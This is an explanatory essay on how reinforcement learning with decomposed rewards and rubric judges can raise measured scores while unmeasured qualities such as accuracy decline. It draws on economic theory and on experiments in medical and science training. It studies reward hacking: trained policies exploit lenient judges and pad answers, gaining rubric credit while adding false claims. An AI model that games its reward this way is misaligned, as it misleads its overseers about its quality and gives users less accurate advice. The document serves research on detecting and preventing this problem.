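# How language models lose qualities that a decomposed reward does not measure

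## How a reward is divided into named qualities

After a large language model has learned from a large body of text, its developers usually refine it by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Many developers use a reward decomposition, in which they score named qualities such as helpfulness, correctness or completeness separately and then combine the scores into one reward. During training, they watch the separate scores for signs that the model is improving in one quality while getting worse in another.

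Those scores can all look good while the answers get worse. The reward may have no score for something the developers care about, or one of its scores may measure something other than the quality it is named after.

### Training a policy on a reward

The model being trained is called the policy. Here, the base model is the policy before the training run. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical training loop. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, a second language model scored them, and an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) used the scores to update the policy. GRPO compares each answer with the others written for the same prompt, then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If the group averages 0.60, an answer that scores 0.76 becomes more likely regardless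 of which qualities produced that score.

The scores often come from a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, sets out the standard recipe. Developers fit the reward $r$ so that the probability of a person preferring answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$ is

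$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \frac{e^{r(y^+)}}{e^{r(y^+)} + e^{r(y^-)}}$$

A lead of one point in reward then corresponds to a 73 per cent chance of preference. The policy $\pi$ trains to make the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over prompts $x$ and answers $y$:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, often the policy's own starting point, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty limits drift, but it doesn't measure whether a change is an improvement.

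A reward only approximates what the developers want. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write $r^*$ for the true objective, which nobody observes directly, and $\tilde r$ for the reward used in training. Reward hacking occurs when training raises $\tilde r$ while $r^*$ falls. This can happen without the policy intending to cheat, because the update favours whatever scores well.

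### Attribute heads

Pairwise comparisons discard much information. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that two answers rated 1 and 5 yield the same label as two answers rated 2 and 3. An alternative is to collect a rating for each quality and train the reward model to predict all the ratings. A model output that scores one named quality is called an attribute head.

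HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, is a clear instance. Annotators rated answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, then took a language model, read off the vector of numbers in its final layer at the end of the answer, and attached a linear layer that converts this vector into five scores. Training minimised the squared difference between the scores and the human ratings. To train a policy, they combined three of the five:

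$$R = 0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

An answer with scores of 3, 4 and 4 receives 1.95 + 3.2 + 1.8 = 6.95, before a final rescaling. Complexity and verbosity also have heads, but their scores are not included in the sum, so a much wordier answer would still receive 6.95 if the other three scores stayed the same. A developer may therefore see a score that is not part of the reward.

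The weights can also vary with the prompt. ArmoRM, Wang and colleagues' reward model, has 19 heads and a small "gating" network that takes the prompt as input and sets the weights, so that safety can count heavily for a dangerous request and lightly for a maths problem. Other developers train a separate reward model for each quality. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) used three in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*: one for the relevance of each sub-sentence, one for the factual accuracy of each sentence, and one for the completeness of the whole answer. The scores from separate models are combined in a weighted sum in the same way as the scores from separate heads.

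### Rubrics and training judges

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for checking an answer, usually written for one prompt. Han, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define its criteria as explicit, clearly organised, mutually independent and separately verifiable.

During training, a language model called the training judge (or, in some papers, the verifier) applies the criteria. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, describes an early related method. The developers wrote simple propositions about an answer, such as "it contains a short apology" or "it contains judgmental language". A grader model estimated the probability that each proposition was true, and the developers added a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score from an ordinary reward model.

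In Gunjal and colleagues' version the rubric supplies the whole reward. A language model writes between 7 and 20 criteria for each prompt, working from a reference answer, and labels each by importance. The judge returns a verdict $c_k$ for every criterion, 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose someone asks what to do about a small burn from a hot pan. The policy's answer is to hold the burn under cool running water for twenty minutes, avoid ice, spread butter on the skin to seal it, cover it with a clean dressing, and expect it to heal within two weeks. First-aid guidance warns against butter, which is a folk remedy. The rubric below is invented, with four criteria and the weights that Gunjal and colleagues attach to their labels.

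| Criterion | Label | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to cool the burn under running water | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Advice to cover the burn with a clean dressing and to leave blisters unbroken | Important | 0.7 | No (nothing on blisters) |
| An estimate of the healing time | Optional | 0.3 | Yes |
| No recommendation of ice | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes |

A pitfall is a common mistake, and an answer earns the pitfall's weight by avoiding it. If the weights add up to 2.9 and an answer earns 1.0 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 2.2, its reward is 2.2 / 2.9, or about 0.76.

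### Why developers want the separate scores

Developers can see what raised or lowered a decomposed reward. In the burn example, the missing advice on blisters lowered the reward by 0.7 / 2.9, or 0.24. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) states more generally that a missing element changes the reward by exactly its weighted contribution. A single overall score doesn't show these contributions. To motivate ArmoRM, Wang and colleagues imagine a high score that is 40 per cent due to helpfulness and 60 per cent due to length. Developers who can see that split can tell that the reward model gives higher scores to long answers, and can shift the weight back to helpfulness.

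Separate criteria are also easier to apply and to revise. Mu and colleagues observed that language models classify more accurately when the question is narrow, such as whether a text contains an apology, than when they must rate an answer against a long policy document. They also say that separate criteria allow more control and are easier to update, because developers can edit a proposition when the rules for good behaviour change, without collecting new human labels. Developers can also adjust the weights on the criteria, as Wu and colleagues did when they varied the weight on relevance to steer the policy towards shorter or longer answers.

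Developers can plot each quality's score during training. Wu and colleagues plotted each of their three rewards against the number of training steps. *Autorubric* (2026) sorted criteria into groups, such as style, format and factual content, and tracked the share of criteria that the policy met from one saved version to the next.

The combined reward cannot show which qualities an answer has, because very different answers can share a total, as *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) notes. In the burn rubric, an answer that recommends cool water and avoids ice earns 1.9 points. So does an answer that never mentions water but covers the dressing, the blisters and the healing time, and avoids ice. Both receive 0.66, although the second omits the essential step of using cool water. *CoCA* (2026) notes that the training update retains only the sum, and a strength on one criterion can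 cancel a weakness on another. A developer would look for the difference in the separate scores.

The separate scores work as a diagnostic only if the list of qualities covers what the developers care about and each score responds to the quality it is named after. If both conditions hold, scores that rise together are good evidence of balanced improvement. If either fails, the scores can all rise while an unmeasured quality declines.

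### Omission, factor collapse and judge error

All four verdicts in the table are correct, but none of them concerns the truth of the answer as a whole. If the policy removed the butter from its answer and changed nothing else, the reward would stay at 0.76. Accuracy is an omitted quality here, one that the developers want but that no score in the reward measures. A more careful judge would not help, because there is no criterion under which to record the fault. The gap matters more as training proceeds, because a policy that adds sentences to meet more criteria also has more chances to make false claims, and those claims do not lower the reward unless they happen to affect an item on the list. Theory and experiment are needed to determine whether training then merely neglects the omitted quality or actively reduces it.

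Adding accuracy to the list of criteria can raise the score of an answer that contains a false claim, if the judge does not check each claim. Giving accuracy a weight of 1.0 brings the total weight to 3.9. A judge that checks each claim finds the false claim about butter and withholds the credit, so the reward falls from 0.76 to 2.2 / 3.9, or 0.56. A judge that gives full credit for accuracy because the answer is clear, confident and well ordered raises the reward to 3.2 / 3.9, or 0.82.

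Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of an answer influences the scores for its separate qualities. It can enter through a judge, as here, or through the human ratings used to train attribute heads. When it is strong enough, it causes factor collapse, in which scores for supposedly different qualities rise and fall together so closely that they provide little more information than a single score. The scores then lack the independence included in Han and colleagues' definition of a rubric, even though the list of qualities is unchanged.

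A little algebra shows how much goes with it. Let every score for an answer equal the same general impression $g$, and let the weights add up to one. The reward is then

$$R = \sum_k w_k g = g$$

whatever the weights are. Doubling the weight on accuracy and reducing the others to compensate changes nothing, and a chart with five curves shows one curve five times. Real scores are never quite identical, but the closer they come to this, the less the developers can learn from them or alter by reweighting.

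Researchers usually look for factor collapse by computing the correlation between scores across many answers, which is 1 for a perfect positive linear relation and 0 for no linear relation. A high correlation suggests collapse but doesn't prove it. Correct answers tend to be more helpful, so some of the strong correlation Wang and colleagues report between correctness and helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 may reflect the answers themselves. A more informative test is to change one quality while holding the rest fixed, such as by adding a factual error to an otherwise sound answer, and check whether only the accuracy score falls.

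Judge error is a different fault, in which the criterion is on the list and has its own meaning, but the training judge credits it to an answer that does not meet it. In the burn rubric, the second criterion requires both a dressing and a warning about blisters. If the judge grants the credit to an answer that includes the dressing but omits the warning, the reward rises from 0.76 to a perfect 1.00. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call this a missing conjunct. They also describe judges that infer content the answer never states, and judges that accept a passage on the right topic in place of the precise claim. *MetaRubric* (2026) tests for such errors by removing the evidence that a criterion requires and checking whether the credit persists.

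Judge error and factor collapse overlap, because the judge that credited the buttered answer with accuracy also made a mistake. Telling them apart requires looking at the pattern of verdicts over many answers. Errors that arise independently on different criteria partly cancel, so with four equally weighted criteria, the variance of the error in the reward is a quarter of the variance on any single criterion. Errors that all come from one general impression do not cancel, so *Rubric-Grounded RL* limits its case for decomposed scoring to errors that are at least partly independent.

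Separating judge error from omission is easier. Mahmoud and colleagues have stronger judges apply the same rubric to the same answers, and credit that these judges reject suggests judge error. They then use rubric-free judges, models that compare answers for overall quality without seeing the rubric. If strong judges with the rubric prefer one answer and rubric-free judges prefer the other, the rubric probably omits a quality that matters. For example, a competent rubric-free judge should prefer the burn answer without the butter to the one with it, while the two versions tie on the original four criteria.

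The main concerns here are omission and factor collapse, and judge error matters mainly as an alternative explanation to rule out. Omission and factor collapse belong together because factor collapse leaves a listed quality unmeasured. Factor collapse is also harder to notice. A reader may see that accuracy is missing from the four-criterion rubric, but in the five-criterion version accuracy is listed, with a large weight and a rising score.

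## What theory predicts for a quality the reward omits

Economists studied incomplete rewards for human workers long before developers used such rewards to train language models. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written expression. Piece rates raise a similar problem, because a factory worker paid per item may make more items of lower quality if quality is hard to check.

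In the main version of the model, how burdensome the work is depends only on the worker's total effort across all tasks. Extra effort on one task makes further effort on every other task more burdensome, so a bonus for measured work draws effort away from the rest. The best contract may then contain no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a home renovation. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worth nothing without these qualities, the owner does better with a fixed fee than with a bonus for punctuality, which would lead the builder to put all his effort into finishing on time. This requires that the builder will do some work without a bonus and will divide his effort as the owner asks.

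A bonus for measured work can also help the unmeasured task. When there are two tasks and the employer can measure only task 1, the best bonus for task 1 is a positive multiple of

$$B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. The fraction is the effort that the worker withdraws from task 2 for each extra unit spent on task 1. If the tasks compete, the fraction is positive and the best bonus is smaller, and sometimes negative. If work on one task makes the other easier, the fraction is negative and the employer should pay more for the measured task than its own value justifies. The sign of this effect also determines whether training on an incomplete reward harms the omitted quality.

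### Optimising an incomplete objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) applies the problem to an AI system that, unlike the worker, has no goodwill and pursues only its stated objective. People care about $L$ attributes of the world, and each attribute $i$ has a lowest possible value $b_i$. People's utility $U$ rises with every attribute. The constraint $C(s) \le 0$ on the state $s$ represents limited resources, and $C$ also rises with every attribute. The system changes the world step by step to maximize a proxy utility that depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes.

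Their example is a recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Utility rises, levels off and then falls, and every other choice of two attributes also eventually leads to a loss. If no attribute can go below zero, the best state gives each attribute a value of 5, for a total of 20. Maximising the sum of the two measured attributes gives each of them about 7.1 and leaves the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1.

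By Theorem 1, if the proxy rises with each attribute it contains, and optimisation converges to a state $s^*$, then every omitted attribute $k$ ends at its minimum, $s^*_k = b_k$. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase proxy utility, so optimisation would not have ended there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that this outcome may still be optimal, since people might gladly give up an attribute that matters little.

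Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. For every utility level $u$, the states with $C(s) \le 0$ and $U(s) \ge u$ must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns help to produce this condition, because each further gain in an attribute brings less utility for the resources it uses. When the condition holds, optimisation can push utility down to any level, however low, if the omitted attribute's minimum is low enough.

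In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth disputes how much this establishes. Neth considers a world with two non-negative attributes, $x$ and $y$. Utility is $x + y$, the constraint is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and the proxy is $x$ alone. Optimising the proxy leads to about $x = 4.25$ and $y = 0$. Utility therefore falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started at $(3, 3)$, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started at $(2, 2)$. The compactness condition holds in both cases, and the lower limit on $y$ prevents the unlimited loss. Neth also points out that the condition excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although a proxy can plainly do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

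Both objections apply to language models. On a rating scale from 0 to 4, accuracy cannot fall below 0, so the prediction of unlimited loss does not hold. Neth proposes a replacement condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute start above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum be worse than the starting state. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that full optimisation leaves people worse off than they began. The condition is plausible for accuracy in medical advice, because no amount of completeness makes up for an answer in which every claim is false. It is less plausible for a quality such as brevity. This result describes full optimisation, and developers normally stop training well before that point.

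Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose two remedies. The first is to have the system hold every omitted attribute at its current value, so that any gain in a suitably built proxy is a gain in utility. The second is to replace the proxy at regular intervals with one that covers the attributes people currently care about most, relative to the resources each one uses. Utility then rises as long as the system wastes nothing and moves slowly between updates. Combining the two, with a proxy that always covers the most and the least valued attributes, leads to the best feasible state. Developers who revise a rubric during training use a version of the second remedy. The KL penalty from the previous section roughly resembles the first, but it restrains all change in the policy, including useful change, rather than only change in the omitted qualities.

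Neth objects that people use proxies because some attributes are hard to measure, yet these remedies depend on measuring or controlling those attributes. He more modestly suggests stopping when the overall outcome starts to get worse. This requires only a sense of whether the outcome is improving, which a rubric-free judge might provide for a language model.

Adding the missing attribute to the list doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) examine proxies that rise with every attribute but trade them off differently from the way people would. They prove that, when the feasible states are bounded, any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling is the optimum of some such proxy, even if people value that state very little. A system that manages a restaurant and tracks both meals served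 and customer satisfaction could therefore sacrifice satisfaction completely. The proof shows that harmful proxies of this kind exist, but not how often training would produce one. In a decomposed reward, accuracy with a very small weight may fare little better than accuracy with none.

### Applying the model to a trained policy

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the economists' model to language models. Its main result rests on four axioms: quality has at least two dimensions, the evaluation does not cover all of them, training changes the policy's behaviour in response to the evaluation, and the policy has finite resources. A fifth axiom applies to agents that use tools: each interacting pair of tools adds a quality of its own. If every pair interacts, 10 tools bring at least 55 qualities and 20 tools at least 210, so developers who add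 a fixed number of checks per tool cover a shrinking share of the qualities as the number of tools grows.

In the model, each quality $i$ depends on the effort $e_i$ that the policy devotes to it, with diminishing returns, and all the efforts add up to at most a budget $B$. Developers value the quality at $w_i$ and the reward values it at $r_i$. The policy behaves as if it gave each quality an effective weight:

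$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\, w_i & \text{if the reward measures quality } i \\ (1-\lambda)\, w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how much the reward drives the policy's behaviour, as opposed to the developers' aims it has already learned. For example, a policy that learned to be accurate in earlier training may keep some of that habit when the reward does not measure accuracy.

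By Proposition 1, the policy gives every unmeasured quality less effort than the best allocation would, at least when both allocations give every quality some effort, and overall quality falls short of the best possible. The proof uses the ratio of each quality's effective weight to its true weight, $D_i = \tilde w_i / w_i$, which Wang and Huang call the distortion index. It equals $1-\lambda$ for every unmeasured quality and is higher for every measured one. If an unmeasured quality received more effort than in the best allocation, the measured qualities would have to receive more too, because their index is higher. The total would then exceed the budget, which is impossible.

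Suppose three qualities matter equally, each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and total effort is 3. The best split spends 1 on each, so each quality is 1. Suppose the reward now omits the third quality, whose effective weight falls to 0.2 while the others stay at 1. The policy divides its effort so that a little more would add the same weighted quality wherever it was spent. With square roots, this makes the quality levels proportional to the weights, so they are $k$, $k$ and $0.2k$. Efforts are the squares of the levels and sum to 3, so $k^2(1 + 1 + 0.04) = 3$ and $k \approx 1.21$. The third quality therefore falls from 1 to about 0.24, while the other two rise to about 1.21.

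| Reward | Total effort | Each measured quality | Third quality | Sum of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers all three | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Omits the third | 3 | 1.21 | 0.24 | 2.67 |
| Omits the third | 3.79 | 1.36 | 0.27 | 3.00 |
| Omits the third | 51 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 11.00 |

If the policy starts from the best split, both monitored scores rise by 21 per cent, the third quality falls by 76 per cent, and the sum of all three falls by 11 per cent. A developer who watches only the first two sees balanced improvement. Raising total effort by about a quarter restores the sum, but the third quality returns to its old level only when total effort reaches 51, which is 17 times the original amount.

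Wang and Huang suggest computing the distortion index before deployment to rank qualities by risk. Developers would estimate $r_i$ by testing how strongly the reward model responds to each quality, and $w_i$ by asking experts or users. The ranking is useful when the qualities matter equally and respond to effort in the same way. Because effort comes from a shared budget, a quality gains or loses effort according to how its index compares with the others. Wang and Huang are therefore wrong to treat an index above 1 as a sign of too much effort and an index below 1 as a sign of too little. In the example, the measured qualities have an index of exactly 1, yet their effort rises from 1 to 1.47, and it still rises to 1.47 if their index is 0.99.

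The claim that distortion is inevitable also goes further than the proof supports. The second axiom requires only that the evaluation have fewer dimensions than quality does. A single score equal to the sum of the three qualities satisfies this axiom, but a policy trained on that score would choose the best split. The proof depends on the reward giving no weight to at least one quality. The number of scores therefore matters less than whether the reward responds to each quality. For example, one overall score that responds to accuracy can protect it better than a rubric of 20 criteria that omits it.

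Wang and Huang recommend both measuring more qualities and strengthening the aims that the policy has absorbed, and they call these repairs complements. In the three-quality example, however, the two repairs act as substitutes. Adding the third quality to the reward recovers 0.33 of total quality when $\lambda$ is 0.8, but only 0.11 when $\lambda$ is 0.5, because a policy that already gives weight to the quality has less to regain.

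### The base model may not be the best possible policy

Proposition 1 compares the trained policy with the best allocation of effort, so it doesn't show whether the policy became worse than the base model, which is what developers usually want to know. Suppose the base model in the example had levels of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, and training raised them to 1.21, 1.21 and 0.24. The proposition still holds, because the omitted quality is far below the 1.00 that a complete reward would have produced, even though all three qualities improved.

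Neth separates these comparisons by defining two kinds of loss. Ideal proxy loss is the shortfall from the best feasible state, and actual proxy loss is the shortfall from the starting state. In his two-attribute world, where the best feasible utility is about 6.6, starting at $(2, 2)$ gives an ideal loss of about 2.4 and an actual loss of −0.25, which is a gain. Wang and Huang's result concerns ideal loss. A claim that training damaged a quality concerns actual loss, so supporting it requires measuring the base model.

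Wang and Huang also assume that the budget is fixed, on the grounds that a model has finite computation when it writes an answer. When an answer's length is limited, a sentence about healing time may also take the place of a warning. But some improvements need no extra room. Removing the advice about butter from the burn answer would shorten it, and the answer would still meet the same criteria. Training can also make the policy more capable, which amounts to a larger budget.

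An omitted quality can also fall even when the policy has ample computation. For example, a longer answer has more chances to contain a false claim. If each claim has a 5 per cent chance of being false, going from 10 claims to 30 raises the average number of false claims from 0.5 to 1.5.

### When measured work also improves the omitted quality

Work on one quality often helps another. A policy that reasons more carefully to meet a rubric's criteria may also make fewer mistakes that the rubric doesn't cover. Wang and Huang say that an omitted quality can "free-ride" on effort spent elsewhere. They argue that this weakens the distortion without removing it, as long as some omitted qualities are imperfectly correlated with the measured ones. Their conclusion is again about the gap from the best allocation. Whether the omitted quality falls below its starting level depends on how much it benefits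 from effort on the measured ones and on how much total effort grows.

The three-quality example can show both effects. Let each unit of effort on a measured quality do as much for the third quality as $s$ units of direct effort, so that

$$q_3 = \sqrt{e_3 + s\,(e_1 + e_2)}$$

The policy starts from the even split, where $q_3 = \sqrt{1 + 2s}$. In the least favourable case, training ends all direct work on the third quality. If total effort is then $E$, the third quality becomes $\sqrt{sE}$, which is an improvement if $sE > 1 + 2s$.

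With effort fixed at 3, this requires $s$ to be above 1, so measured work would have to help the third quality more than direct work does. If total effort doubles to 6, $s$ only has to be above 0.25. At $s = 0.5$, the third quality starts at 1.41, falls to 1.22 under the fixed budget and rises to 1.73 under the doubled one. Moderate benefits from measured work therefore protect an omitted quality only if training also makes the policy more capable or uses resources that the base model was wasting. This combination is one possible reason that rubric training improved overall quality in some domains.

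### Observations that separate competition from complementarity

Developers can look for competition before they train. For a fixed prompt, the policy that maximises the reward minus the KL penalty has the form

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, r(x,y)}, \qquad \eta = 1/\beta$$

As $\eta$ increases from zero, this policy moves away from the reference model, and the average value of any quality $q$ changes at the rate

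$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[q]}{d\eta} = \mathrm{Cov}(q, r)$$

The covariance is computed over the policy's own answers to that prompt. Training lowers accuracy if the answers with higher rewards tend to be less accurate, and raises it if they tend to be more accurate, even though no criterion measures accuracy. If the covariance is near zero, training at first barely changes accuracy. Developers can estimate the covariance by sampling answers from the base model and having experts check them. Real training only approximates the formula, but the sign of the covariance is a useful forecast of whether accuracy will rise or fall early in training, and it requires no assumption about a budget.

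A prediction about an omitted quality can hold for only part of training. Early on, a policy may correct careless faults that lower every quality at once, so the measured and omitted qualities improve together. Once those faults are corrected, further increases in reward may lower the omitted quality, as in the recommendation example, where utility rose before it fell. Developers need to measure the omitted quality in the base model and in several saved versions of the policy, because an improvement halfway through training doesn't rule out a later decline.

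A second training run gives stronger evidence. The developers add the omitted quality to the reward, keep everything else the same, and compare the two trained policies. If the qualities compete, the scores already in the reward should end lower in the second run. In the three-quality example, they end at 1.00 instead of 1.21. If improving the measured qualities also improves the omitted one, adding it to the reward should lower the other scores only a little.

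Developers can help identify why accuracy competes with the rewarded qualities by allowing longer answers, or more computation before the policy answers, and training again on the same incomplete reward. If accuracy suffered because the policy lacked room for it, the extra room should reduce the damage. Longer answers should instead contain more false claims if accuracy suffered because every added claim carried a risk of error.

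## Medical and science rubrics that rewarded completeness and lost accuracy

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained policies on medical and science rubrics and compared them with the base model. The clearest result was in medicine, where three leading language models preferred the trained policy's answers when they judged with the rubric, but the base model's answers when they judged without it.

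### Four training runs

In their main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a dataset of detailed criteria that language models wrote for each prompt. A sample of 500 prompts had about 26 criteria each.

In each field, the researchers trained the policy once with a weak judge and once with a strong one, keeping the other settings the same. To choose the judges, they had several candidates grade the base model's answers and compared the results with the verdicts of a reference panel made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, matched the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical verdicts and 76 per cent of science verdicts. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, matched it on 92 per cent in both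 fields. Most of the weak judge's errors were criteria it marked as met when the panel did not. In science, these errors made up 20 per cent of all criteria.

The panel of three models took no part in training. After training, it judged the answers with and without the rubric, to distinguish judge error from omissions in the rubric. Because the same models judged both ways, a difference in the judges' capability cannot explain a conflict between the two results.

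Mahmoud and colleagues also checked the panel against medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field as met or unmet. The panel members scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights "met" and "unmet" equally and is 100 for perfect agreement. The strong training judge scored 80. On criteria from HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more (0.707, on a scale where 1 is perfect) than physicians agreed with each other (0.681). Models are therefore a reasonable substitute for a second expert in deciding whether an answer meets a single criterion. Experts did not judge which of two whole answers was better in either check.

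### How much credit the judges gave in error

Mahmoud and colleagues examined the policy every 25 training steps and looked at the criteria for which it had just begun to earn credit. They define the exploitation rate as the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w N J}{\sum w N}$$

$w$ is the weight of a criterion. $N$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not 25 steps earlier, and $J$ is 1 if all three panel members find it unmet. The rate excludes credit the policy already had, so it describes what the policy is currently learning.

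With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. By the end of the medical run, about two thirds of the newly earned credit was for criteria that no panel member marked as met. The training judge's reward kept rising while the panel's levelled off. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend. The strong judge made far fewer errors, but of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. When trained against the weak judge in medicine, larger Qwen policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same rise as the small one.

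HealthBench scores followed a similar course. The weak-judge medical policy improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. (The paper's text says a quarter, but the scores in its table give 19 per cent.) The strong-judge policy reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

### The medical run with the strong judge

Judge error does not seem to be the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a policy trained with the strong judge to the base model on 500 medical prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4 per cent when it did not.

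The comparisons with and without the rubric also conflict on individual prompts. Both had a majority-vote winner on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, or 70 per cent, the trained policy won with the rubric and the base model won without it. The reverse happened on only 8.

The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The table gives their average ratings, along with the changes when the same policy answered HealthBench questions.

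| Quality | Base model | Trained policy | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The judges' instructions define a factual correctness rating of 5 as one or two incorrect claims and a rating of 3 as three or four, so the drop of 0.85 amounts to roughly one more false claim per answer. Because the rating depends on the number of errors, regardless of how many true claims the answer contains, a longer answer can score lower even if each of its sentences is as reliable as before.

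On HealthBench the overall rating fell by only 0.24. The questions themselves are a likely reason. The policy's answers grew to 1.7 times their original length on HealthBench, compared with 2.8 times on the RubricHub prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues say the smaller effects fit HealthBench's more balanced criteria, but those criteria cannot explain the ratings in the table, because neither the policy nor the rubric-free judges saw them.

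The instructions given to the rubric-free judges favoured the base model's style. Mahmoud and colleagues told them to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. This is a sensible standard for medical advice, but the 78.4 per cent depends partly on how those instructions weighed accuracy and brevity against completeness, and different instructions might shrink it. No doctors or patients compared the answers.

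### The other three runs

Mahmoud and colleagues report the overall decline in the strong-judge medical run as 1.02 in one place and 0.95 in another, without explaining the difference. The first figure matches the average of the declines in the three judges' ratings: 0.94 for GPT-5.4, 1.39 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.74 for Claude Opus 4.6. The second appears in a comparison of all four runs, and the chart for it uses GPT-5.4 alone, so 0.95 is almost certainly the GPT-5.4 figure, although it is 0.01 higher than the 0.94 reported for that judge.

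The overall changes below therefore appear to come from GPT-5.4 and should be compared only with one another.

| Run | Exploitation rate | Growth in answer length | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 39% rising to 65% | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
| Medicine, strong judge | 15–21% | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
| Science, weak judge | 63% rising to 75% | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
| Science, strong judge | 19–28% | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

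The strong judge removed 58 per cent of the decline in medicine and 81 per cent in science, more than the rough halving described in the paper. Judge error was therefore probably the larger cause of damage in science, where the policy trained with the strong judge still lost to its base model overall but won on 37.6 per cent of prompts. The evidence that damage came from qualities the rubric left out rests mainly on medicine. Some judge error remained in the medical run, but it cannot explain the reversal, because the panel found a real gain on the rubric and still rated the answers worse.

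Each of the four results comes from a single training run, and results can vary by chance between runs. A separate team, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), repeated the experiment in *Eat Your Precision* with the same base model, rubric dataset and rubric-free instructions, but with a different training judge and with GPT-5.4 as the evaluator. Their trained policy beat the base model on 3.1 per cent of medical prompts and 38.6 per cent of science prompts. In medicine, completeness rose by 0.51 while factual correctness fell by 1.13, and the average answer grew from 2,432 characters to 9,195. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also found the medical reversal across three runs with different random seeds, although it attributes the reversal to summing the criteria. The direction of the medical result therefore looks reliable, at least for small policies, but its size varies considerably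 between set-ups.

### Rewards for what an answer contains

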